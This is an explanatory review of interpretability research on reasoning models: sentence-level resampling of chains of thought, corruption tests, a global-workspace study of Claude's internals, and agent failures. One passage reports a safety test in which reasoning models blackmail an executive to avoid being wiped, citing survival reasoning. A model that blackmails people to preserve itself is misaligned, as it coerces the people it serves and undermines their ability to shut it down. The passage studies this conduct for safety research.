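In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) changed a model's chain of thought one sentence at a time. They mainly studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, using ten correct and ten incorrect solutions to competition math problems.

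To measure how much a sentence matters, they keep everything before it and let the model write 100 new continuations from that point. Some of these begin with a paraphrase of the original sentence, which is hardly a change at all. A separate small model therefore turns the old and new sentences into vectors, and the researchers keep only the continuations where the two have a cosine similarity below 0.8. They compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence:

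importance = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)]

The sum runs over all final answers a. p is the share of continuations that reach a when a sentence with a different meaning replaces the original, and q is the share that reach a when the original stays. If the two distributions of answers are the same, the importance is zero.

Suppose a problem has two plausible answers, 19 and 20, and the continuations come out like this:

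| First sentence of the continuation | Continuations | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Replacement with a different meaning | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Paraphrase | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = −0.28 + 0.66 = 0.38. Including the paraphrases would change p to 0.6 and 0.4 and lower the importance to 0.10.

These estimates are noisy. With 100 continuations in one group, 50 in the other and answers split about evenly, chance alone produces a difference of more than 17 percentage points about one time in 20. So in a chain of 100 sentences where none mattered, about five would still seem to matter. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that the measure becomes unreliable when few replacements differ in meaning, for instance fewer than ten.

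One problem in the study asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. Between sentences 6 and 12 of the reasoning, the continuations became less and less likely to end in the right answer. At sentence 13 the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the share of right answers jumped. Forced answers missed this jump because the model had chosen a good method but had not yet carried it out. Earlier experiments also relied on forced answers, so the commitment points they found may come later than the sentences that made the answers likely.

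On average, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier," mattered most. Sentences that recalled facts or did calculations mattered less, although calculations were the most common type, at 33% of all sentences. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern.

A calculation that the model gets right every time scores low even if the answer depends on it completely, because the measure finds the places where the reasoning could have gone another way. Once the model has written "5² × π", for example, the next step is nearly fixed, and most replacements have the same meaning as the original.

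### Which later sentences depend on it

The same paper has two methods for examining the model's internals. One uses attention heads. Each layer has several, and each head has its own weights for how much a token draws on each earlier token. For every head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention that each sentence received from all later sentences. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. Receiver heads gave more attention to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. The researchers acknowledge that these results are confounded with a sentence's position in the chain.

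Their other method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change at each later sentence. In the binary-digits problem, blocking sentence 12, where the model set out to recheck its answer of 20, strongly affected predictions at sentence 43, where it noted the discrepancy between 19 and 20. Blocking sentence 12 also affected predictions at sentence 66, where the model explained the error. These links gave the researchers a plausible outline of how the model corrected itself.

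Resampling can also show how one sentence affects a later one. In a problem about page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would later say it would go through each step again.

This resampling takes a lot of compute, since a chain of 100 sentences needs about 10,000 continuations. Agents need even more, because each continuation in which the web-shop agent edits the file differently needs its own run of the tests. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes training probes to predict a sentence's importance from hidden states instead. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete each sentence in turn and measure how much less probable the rest of the original text becomes, which takes only about one pass through the model per sentence. On grade-school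 mathematics, their scores matched the model's behaviour up to 15 to 30% better than the attention-blocking method did, depending on the model. But the scores only show which sentences made this particular text likely, not what the model would have written instead.

### Ideas that come back

A model can write the same idea again a few sentences after a researcher removes it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds of replacement it takes before the sentence's content stops reappearing. The researchers used a well-known safety test in which an AI assistant reads company email and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the assistant. They took 20 chains of thought from each of four reasoning models, all of which ended in blackmail.

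Sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" vanished after one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Plans, such as emailing the executive about the affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival was mostly justification after the fact. They don't claim to have ruled out a self-preservation motive, which the model could have without stating it.

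The result for plans is less informative than it looks, because the measure uses only continuations in which the removed idea never returns. A model that never again plans to expose the affair can hardly commit blackmail. The result for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, since a model can easily commit blackmail without mentioning its survival.

Macar and colleagues also tried to prevent the blackmail by inserting doubts or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences changed the outcome very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point worked much better, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. In their 2026 slides, the researchers attribute this to error correction triggered by unnatural text, as if the model treated it as "not me" or "not relevant". Yet handwritten sentences shifted the plan in the next few words almost as often as the model's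 own sentences did (65% of the blackmail cases versus 67%), which suggests that the effects of many handwritten sentences wore off later.

Some influences on a model's reasoning build up gradually, so a search for one decisive sentence would miss them. In one experiment, researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" and selected reasoning chains that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the questions and pasted in progressively longer portions of these chains after them. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually with each added sentence.

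### Corrupted chains and the answer line

In an older experiment that takes less compute, researchers give a model a finished chain of thought with some steps corrupted and ask for the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic used such tests in 2023 to find out whether models rely on their stated reasoning. If errors in the last steps harm the answer most, those steps would seem to matter most.

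Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a simpler explanation. Worked solutions in common benchmarks end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so corrupting the last steps also corrupts the stated answer. Garcia corrupted each third of the solutions to grade-school problems, with and without that line. Qwen 2.5-3B then gave the right answer this often:

| Steps corrupted | With the answer line | Without it |
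|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

Corrupting the last third cost 76 percentage points with the answer line and 4 without it. The model managed only 6% from the question alone, so it did need the solution. Another experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
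|---|---|---|
| Right steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

The model mostly copied the stated answer. An earlier paper, *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025), also found that models rely more on a visible answer than on the reasoning. The answer's position also matters. In Qwen 2.5-7B, a wrong answer on the last line misled the model in 59% of cases, but the same answer in a header above the question did so in only 2%.

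Earlier corruption experiments that found the last steps most important didn't control for the answer line, so they may have located the stated answer rather than the reasoning that produced it. When Garcia repeated Lanham and colleagues' procedure on an open model, the last steps no longer appeared important once the answer line was removed. Corruption can still reveal steps that matter. On artificial problems whose early steps defined the quantities and whose last steps didn't state the answer, corrupting the first third of the reasoning cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%.

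Copying also becomes rarer in larger models. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the share of wrong answers copied fell from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Factors other than size also matter, since the newer Qwen3-14B copied 48%. Garcia tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest current models.

A model that copies an answer from a finished solution may still work the answer out when it writes its own solution. Garcia had two Qwen 2.5 models solve 200 problems each, stopped them after every step and asked for the answer. Of the problems it eventually got right, the smaller model had the correct answer after the first step in 3.5% of cases, and the larger model in 4.1%. Even the upper ends of the uncertainty ranges, 9% and 10%, are low. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 2% after one step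 to 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% at the end. This agrees with Kudo and colleagues' finding that small models do arithmetic as they write it. But the test counts only correct answers, so it can't detect a model that settles early on a wrong one.

### Disturbing a chain while the model writes it

A researcher can corrupt one reasoning step, delete everything after it and let the model continue, so that the model isn't given a finished answer. Jia and Mu (2026) did this 21,238 times with Gemma-2-9B in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, using only chains that had originally led to a correct answer. The corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The last figure may be too high, because human annotators judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of one group of these cases.

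The kind of error mattered much less than the task. Wrong numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on a harder set of arithmetic problems. The original question is still in the text after a step is damaged, so the model can redo that step as it continues. Recovery shows that the model didn't need that particular sentence, but it may still have needed to write the calculation down somewhere. Jia and Mu therefore go too far when they infer that the written reasoning is largely decorative on easy tasks.

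In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report the closest equivalent to a timed pulse of brain stimulation. They disturbed the chains of thought of nine reasoning models 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through. The seven disturbances included random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, a false mathematical fact and a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. The models usually recovered, larger ones more reliably, but noise or false information could more than triple the chain's length. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy, apparently because it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", which help models catch errors.

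Early disturbances did more harm than late ones. In a brain, that would suggest an early critical period, because a magnetic pulse ends almost at once. But a false sentence stays in the text and can affect every later token, so an early disturbance also lasts longer. To separate timing from duration, researchers could delete the inserted sentence after a fixed number of steps, along with the hidden states computed from it. Even then, the model's later sentences might repeat the false claim.

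### Exact interventions and their limits

Molaison and K.F. differed in age, education and cause of injury as well as in where the damage was. With a model, a researcher can make two different lesions in identical copies and then undo both. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) emphasises that removing part of a model, unlike a brain injury, is exact, verifiable and reproducible. The ability to rerun a model exactly is an even larger advantage, and all the resampling experiments rely on it. Bogdan, who has a background in neuroscience, doubts that AI researchers owe ablation to that field, since nearly every science increases or decreases things to see what happens.

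Even when researchers control exactly what they change, other parts of the system can compensate. After a stroke, patients often regain some speech as other brain tissue takes over. Bogdan and colleagues removed 128 of their model's 1,920 attention heads without significantly changing its accuracy on 32 mathematics problems. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37%. Someone who removed only 128 would have wrongly concluded that receiver heads don't matter. Models also compensate in their chains of thought, by restating a deleted idea or correcting a false one.

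An intervention can also put the system into a state it would never reach by itself. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking all attention to a sentence does this. Garcia found that when "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." replaced the answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the answer with the wrong sign in 94 of 100 problems, even with no reasoning step corrupted. A more neutral sentence removed most of this effect, but accuracy was still only 27%, compared with 61% with the original line. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects of a lesion as a stress test, not as evidence of what the missing part normally does.

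That paper compared damaged models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. Damage to earlier layers mostly affected meaning and grammar, and damage to deeper layers affected sounds and fluency. Some damaged models resembled certain groups of patients, but models and patients differed greatly in how often symptoms occurred and which ones occurred together. Symptom maps from human patients are therefore a poor guide to where similar functions occur in a language model.

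Double dissociations are hard to establish even with perfect lesions, because a researcher has to compare damage on two different tests. A ten-point loss in comprehension isn't necessarily equal to a ten-point loss in writing. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed single components of language models to see whether comprehension and production suffered differently, and later withdrew two of its measures. One depended on how the two scores were scaled. The other showed an apparent link between the abilities that came from a term both scores shared.

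## Testing a theory of conscious access on a language model

Researchers can lesion a language model or train a probe on it without a theory of how the brain works, but in 2026 a team at Anthropic started from one. The theory tries to explain why people can report only a small part of what their brains process. The team looked inside Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a counterpart to what the theory describes, and two of the researchers who developed the theory then suggested further tests. This work concerns function, meaning what a system can do with the information it holds. The experiments can't show whether a model feels anything, and Anthropic's researchers take no position on that.

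### The theory and its signatures in time

People notice almost nothing of how their brains recognise faces, parse sentences and keep their bodies upright. Bernard Baars suggested in 1988 that specialised processors do this work largely in isolation. In his theory, a little information at a time enters a shared store, the global workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind or use it for a new task. Researchers call such information consciously accessible.

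Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that neurons with long fibres do this by amplifying one representation and spreading it across the brain. These neurons are most common in the prefrontal and parietal cortex and in the parts of the temporal cortex that handle later stages of processing. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes two signatures that researchers can look for in recordings and response times.

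One is ignition. When a person notices a picture or sound, brain activity jumps about 250 milliseconds after it appears, amplifies itself and settles into a lasting state across many regions. A stimulus too weak to notice triggers only a brief wave of activity in specialised circuits. When researchers repeatedly present the same stimulus at the threshold of noticing, the responses fall into two groups, with and without ignition.

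The other signature is limited capacity. The workspace handles one representation at a time, so people absorbed in a task can fail to see someone walk past in a gorilla suit. When two tasks compete, the second may have to wait hundreds of milliseconds, a delay known as the psychological refractory period.

### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put a consciously accessible thought into words when asked. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used this as their search criterion in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They looked for directions in the hidden state that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

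Suppose a researcher slightly changes the hidden state of token t at layer l. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden state of that token and of later tokens. For very small changes the effect is proportional to the change, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix:

J(l) = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, l), over many prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

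They used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and obtained one matrix per layer. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by J(l), normalise the result, and apply W, the matrix that the model itself uses to score possible next tokens:

scores = W · norm(J(l) h(t, l))

The words with the highest scores are the readout of this Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

Averaging over passages helps separate a direction's general effect on what the model says from its effect in one particular passage. Suppose a small push along direction A changes the score for "spider" by +0.3, +0.2 and +0.4 in three unrelated passages, and a push along direction B changes it by +0.9, −0.5 and −0.4. B has the largest effect in a single passage, but its average effect is zero. A's average is +0.3, so A is the better candidate for a general way of making "spider" available.

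An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(l) and applies W directly. It assumes that every layer encodes words as the last layer does, so it works well in late layers and poorly in earlier ones.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction at each layer, but typically only about 25 of these directions are active above chance at once. The J-space is the set of hidden states formed by adding together a few J-lens directions in positive amounts. The same artificial neurons also carry everything else, so the J-space isn't a separate part of the network. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

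Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. Below layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 92, they show concepts that may be absent from both the prompt and the answer. After that, they mainly show the next word.

### Swapping a concept

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the hidden state lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and exchanged the two amounts, which changed the answer from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps like this produced the intended answer on 70% of 50 such two-step questions.

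Swapping the intermediate concept, the animal, took effect about 17% earlier in the stack than swapping the answer. If the "spider" direction only worked because it contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Since the researchers chose these directions for their effect on the output, they also needed to know whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. They estimated each concept's representation without the J-lens, split it into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part separately:

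| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers, when naming an item the model had thought of | New answer ranked first, in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the separate estimate | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in the naming experiment and roughly 10 to 15% in the two-step questions. Most of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the J-space at later layers, because it largely disappeared when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

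A workspace should also make one representation available for many purposes. The same swap from France to China changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers at normal strength. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words may not match how it represents numbers.

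The best evidence that the J-space has a special role comes from comparing tasks that require the same fact. While Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages. All three tasks depend on knowing the language, but only the first two depend on its representation in the J-space.

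### Holding a concept in mind, and removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. The J-lens showed "orange" while Claude copied the word "crookedly". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The copied text contained no sign of the fruit or the arithmetic.

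Whether Claude can control these contents is less clear. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it into the J-space on most trials, and telling Claude to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling Claude not to think about the concept did little to keep it out, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Calling the concept irrelevant did reduce it below the level produced by a mention alone.

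Another experiment compared imagining Python code with reading it. When Claude was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, the J-lens showed a large rise in "python". A probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely responded to this instruction, though it responded strongly to real Python code. The instruction changed the J-space but left the rest of Claude's representation of the code nearly unchanged.

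To see which abilities need the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token across a band of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was about to write. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance barely dropped on multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment and finding answers in a given text. Translation, summaries and sonnets fell below the level of Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model.

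Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. But the model also did much worse on open trivia questions, which mostly need simple recall, and the tasks it could still do well mostly let it choose among options or copy from a text. The division could therefore partly be between recognising an answer and producing one. The ablation spared the most likely next words, but it could still have removed words that would come a little later in the answer, so this explanation remains possible. The Spanish experiment is harder to explain this way, because continuing a passage also requires Claude to produce text.

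### What the theory's authors wanted to test

Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, which grew out of several rounds of exchanges in May and June 2026 with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project. Anthropic was still revising its paper at the time, partly in response to their questions, and they mark the results that arrived after their first draft. Dehaene also acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help write that draft. The commentary is therefore not an independent check. But they asked for some of the tests before Anthropic had results, so those results weren't simply found first and matched to the theory afterwards.

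| Test | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Ignition with an ambiguous word | Run |
| Ignition with an image of varying contrast | Proposed |
| Capacity and competing tasks | Run |
| Naming against avoiding a concept | Run |
| Monitoring of errors | Run in part |
| Trace conditioning | Preliminary, without published figures |
| Local-global test | Proposed |

**Ignition.** Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries:

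input = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

They varied α from 0 to 1, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer they scored the hidden state's position between its value for pure B (0) and its value for pure A (1). In early layers this score rose smoothly with α. From about layer 38 it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them. For the most ambiguous blends, scores in early layers clustered around 0.5, while those in later layers formed two groups, as human responses do at threshold.

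The split appeared first in the J-space and a little later in the rest of the hidden state. That fits the theory, but a network might turn a blurred input into a familiar word whether or not it has a workspace. The experiment also tests which of two concepts dominates, whereas many human experiments test whether a faint stimulus reaches awareness at all. Dehaene and Naccache propose testing this by gradually raising an image's contrast and checking whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. Even a sudden switch wouldn't reproduce the lasting, self-amplifying activity seen in the brain.

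**Capacity.** Twenty-five active concepts would be far more than the three or four items people can typically hold in working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspected the figure was too high, because several words can describe one idea. Gurnee and colleagues then gave Claude lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared in the J-lens readouts at any point, and one or two in a single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few words, including animals Claude had not yet read. The J-space apparently represented the category through many of its members. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

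The effect of competing tasks depended on the kind of task. Claude held two concepts in mind at the same token about as often as chance would predict (46% against 53%). But when it had to hold a concept in mind while doing a sum, the concept and the answer appeared together at only 9% of the tokens where either appeared, against 29% by chance. Adding the concept also meant that the answer reached the J-lens's top five in 72% of responses, down from 95%. These figures show interference, but they measure how often each item appeared, not whether it was delayed. A refractory period like the one in humans would make the answer appear at a later layer or token.

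Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude clues such as croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country they implied or a different one. Psychologists use similar tasks because avoiding the obvious answer takes deliberate control. The researchers ablated the direction for the implied concept on 63 items that Claude handled well under both instructions.

Ablating the concept in layers 38 to 54 barely changed how often Claude named it when asked to, but made Claude fail to avoid it about five times as often. Ablating it in layers 75 to 92 made Claude less likely to say it, whether the instruction was to name it or avoid it. Ablating another concept from the same category in layers 38 to 54 affected avoidance much less. Claude apparently needs an early representation of France to avoid saying it, but not to name it. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the prefrontal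 cortex's role in suppressing a strong response.

In a conditioning experiment, a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye. People can learn the link without awareness if the tone and the puff overlap. In trace conditioning, where a gap of one or two seconds separates them, learning depends on conscious access. Dehaene and Naccache attribute this to the need to keep the tone active during the gap. Lindsey proposed a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of other words in between. For example, "violin" always leads to "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

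Longer gaps may simply make the task harder, and any damage may impair a harder task more. A fair comparison would include an equally difficult prediction without a gap. The parallel is also weaker than it looks, because Claude can retrieve "violin" through attention when needed and doesn't have to keep it active.

In the local-global test, a person repeatedly hears the same sequence, such as four identical sounds followed by a different one. The last sound breaks the local pattern each time but fits the overall rule, so five identical sounds would break the rule. The brain detects local changes even in sleep or coma, but detecting a break in the overall rule depends on consciousness. King and Dehaene's decoding experiments with sounds and rare melodies used the same contrast. For a language model, the theory predicts that removing the J-space would harm predictions based on the overall rule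 and spare local ones. Dehaene and Naccache don't report a result.

**Error monitoring.** The theorists also expect a workspace to support a system's knowledge of its own states. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about a concept, "damn" appeared in the J-lens on 82% of trials and words such as "failure" on 93%. Before the model was trained to act as an assistant, the figures were 30% and 17%. Neither kind of word appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. But Claude failed to suppress the concept on nearly every trial, so the words could be a reaction to the instruction rather than to the failure. Comparing failed suppressions with successful ones would help separate these explanations.

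### Can layers and tokens replace a loop?

Loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace, so activity can continue without new input. Transformers only react to input, and Dehaene and Naccache consider their lack of such loops a key difference from the brain. A model also can't reproduce the spontaneous activity of a resting brain, where researchers find some of the known signatures of consciousness.

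Depth might make up for part of this. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes depth, one of several possible time axes discussed at the start, as playing the role that time plays in the brain. A loop repeats the same computation, and a stack of layers can do the same for a limited number of steps if each layer performs that computation. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a transformer can do more than repeat one computation, since its layers can differ.

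The calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 shows such a sequence. In Claude Opus 4.5, 21 reached the top of the J-lens readout at about layer 71, and 42 followed about eight layers later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. At that pace, the 21 layers between layer 71 and the end of the workspace band leave room for only two or three steps. One calculation can't establish a general speed, but the number of steps is limited because the model can't add layers the way a brain can keep a thought going for another second.

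Experiments on a smaller open model show how this limit might cause trouble. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, asked Gemma-3-4B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" and, from layer 23 of 34, at the last word of the question. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" usually led the model to answer Sacramento, but the same swap at the last word made it answer California. The concept was readable in both places, but the model used it for further reasoning only at "Dallas". At the last word, there may have been too few layers left to look up a capital, although the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

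Writing more tokens removes the fixed limit on the number of steps, because each new token starts again at the bottom of the stack. Ablating the J-space reduced Claude's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems much less when it solved them in writing than when it answered at once. This supports the idea that written text can do some of the J-space's work. Zahedi and colleagues' results also suggest that some tasks need the text. When Gemma answered simple factual questions correctly, the J-lens ranked the final answer first somewhere in the prompt 92% of the time, before the model wrote any reasoning. For puzzles about putting objects in order, this happened only 5% of the time, no more often than for a wrong answer. Zahedi and colleagues didn't test whether Gemma used the early answers.

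The loop through text carries little information, however. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each written token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state in Gemma-3-4B contains 2,560 numbers. Attention passes much more information to later tokens, but it can't send a result back down to lower layers.

Attention also explains how J-space contents can last without a loop. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that most strongly copy J-space content from token to token. When the researchers injected a concept, Claude reported it 54% of the time with these heads intact and 9% of the time with them removed. Removing other heads from the same layers caused no drop. The contents seem to persist partly because attention keeps copying them to later tokens, whereas brain activity can sustain itself.

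Dehaene and Naccache add that all past tokens remain equally available to attention, so Claude's relation to time must be very different from a person's. A small J-space therefore doesn't imply a short memory. At the end of the 80-word lists, Claude had about six unrelated words in its J-space, but the earlier ones were still in its context, where attention could retrieve them. A person who lost those words from working memory couldn't look them up.

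Layers and written tokens therefore replace different parts of what a loop does. Layers allow a short series of steps that the model doesn't write out. Written tokens allow a long series, but little information can pass from one step to the next. Neither keeps anything active while the model waits for input, as when the web-shop agent waits for its tests.

### Replications and a simpler explanation

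Several people outside Anthropic have reproduced parts of the work on open models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the lens to the spider question in Gemma-3-4B. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34, and words such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. *JLence* reimplements the method from its description for four Qwen and Gemma models, and Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* lets visitors try the lens on a Qwen model.

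Zahedi and colleagues give the most detailed figures. Swapping J-lens directions at the city's name produced the new capital in 92% of trials with US states and 98% with countries, compared with 38% and 25% for the logit lens's directions. The J-lens swap almost never worked for finding opposites or translating into French, although copying the word's whole hidden state from another prompt usually did. The J-lens worked less well on words with many meanings, probably because averaging over contexts blurs those meanings together. Its failure to show a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

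Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), an invited review, includes a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda finds the evidence for silent intermediate steps strong, but explains them without a theory of consciousness. A model that solves a problem in several steps must store the intermediate results somewhere. If many parts of the network use the same concept, storing it in a consistent direction is efficient. Nanda calls this a working memory and regards the J-lens as an approximate way to read it.

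In some of Nanda's prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. That would also happen if France and Paris shared a general direction for "Frenchness" and the model answered without a separate step. Nanda thinks the depth difference in Claude makes this explanation unlikely to hold in general. He considers the finding important whether or not it resembles a global workspace, but warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the results are known.

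The simpler account also explains many of the results of Dehaene and Naccache's tests. To avoid naming France, for instance, a model must first work out that the clues point to France and then choose something else, so France is an intermediate result. When the task is to name France, France is the final answer, and the later layers may be able to work it out again from the clues. Stronger evidence for a workspace would be a bottleneck that forces the model to do unrelated tasks one at a time, or separate specialised modules that communicate through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated such modules.

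### Other theories of consciousness

Recurrent processing theory holds that information becomes conscious only when later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones. Taken literally, the theory rules out consciousness in a single pass through a transformer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number of successive steps may matter more than this feedback. That would change the theory, and their experiments don't show that it needs changing.

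Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own representations. Supporters often cite blindsight, in which people with brain damage can guess where an object is while denying that they see it. Claude did something similar when it continued text with lines of a fixed length. It broke the lines in about the right place without any sign of the character count in the J-space, but the count appeared there when the researchers asked Claude for it. It isn't clear that this makes the J-space a higher-order representation, because the J-space may only hold the same information in a form that Claude can report.

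Attention schema theory holds that people report experiences because the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. While Claude held a concept in mind, the J-lens also showed words such as "thinking" and "focused", often at earlier layers than the concept. This is roughly what the theory predicts, although the presence of these words doesn't show that Claude uses them to control its attention.

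Dehaene and Naccache accept that the findings are compatible with higher-order and attention schema theories, but argue that those theories suggest fewer concrete things to look for. Gurnee and colleagues' results are not evidence for or against some other theories, which tie consciousness to living tissue or to the physical structure of the brain.

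## Following agents through many actions

The experiments on Claude's J-space, like most of those before them, concerned a single answer or a short piece of text. An agent's run can last dozens of turns, and one early mistake can affect every turn that follows. The environment also responds to the agent's actions, and the same action may work today and fail tomorrow because a website has changed. Some of the agent's memory is stored in files and tools, which a recording of the model's hidden states doesn't cover.

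*From Features to Actions* (2026) therefore defines success and failure for the whole run instead of a single decision. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that an explanation of one step can be correct without explaining why the run failed. Suppose the web-shop agent opens an outdated copy of the delivery file in its first turn and then carefully repairs it. The hidden states during the repair would show competent work, but the shop would still charge twice because the agent had repaired the wrong copy.

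### Failures that develop over a run

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) separates surface-level failures from trajectory-level ones. A surface-level failure, such as a missing bracket in a command, is visible in the text. In the paper's example of a trajectory-level failure, an agent has to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on ESPN's website. It searches Google and clicks on a result, and neither command contains an error, but the agent ends up on Wikipedia instead of ESPN.

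They argue that the usual methods for locating a mechanism rely on assumptions that hold for surface-level errors but fail for trajectory-level ones. One is that a few components or tokens cause the behaviour. Another is that a researcher can find two nearly identical situations and swap hidden states between them, which stops working once a single different action has led two runs to different pages. A third is that the model is a closed system, although the outcome of an action depends partly on the website.

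Aghzal and colleagues studied an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that worked on live websites. On each page it had to choose from a list of possible actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions referred to page elements that weren't on the list. On a used-car site, for example, it typed into a search box that didn't exist when it should have clicked a "Shop" link. They tried strengthening some attention heads and weakening some layers. The best combination fixed only 8.9% of these errors and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions.

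A simple probe did much better, predicting the invented elements with an AUC of 0.80 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Steering with a probe from a slightly later token removed 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. When the researchers changed only the format of the action list, steering removed 58% of the errors, so the probe's direction was partly tied to the format.

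Aghzal and colleagues suggest that the early signal may reflect context built up over previous turns. The probe can't show this, because by the end of the prompt the model has also processed the current page, and the probe may have detected that the page lacked the kind of element the model needed. To trace the error to an earlier turn, they would have to change something in that turn and see whether the invented element disappeared.

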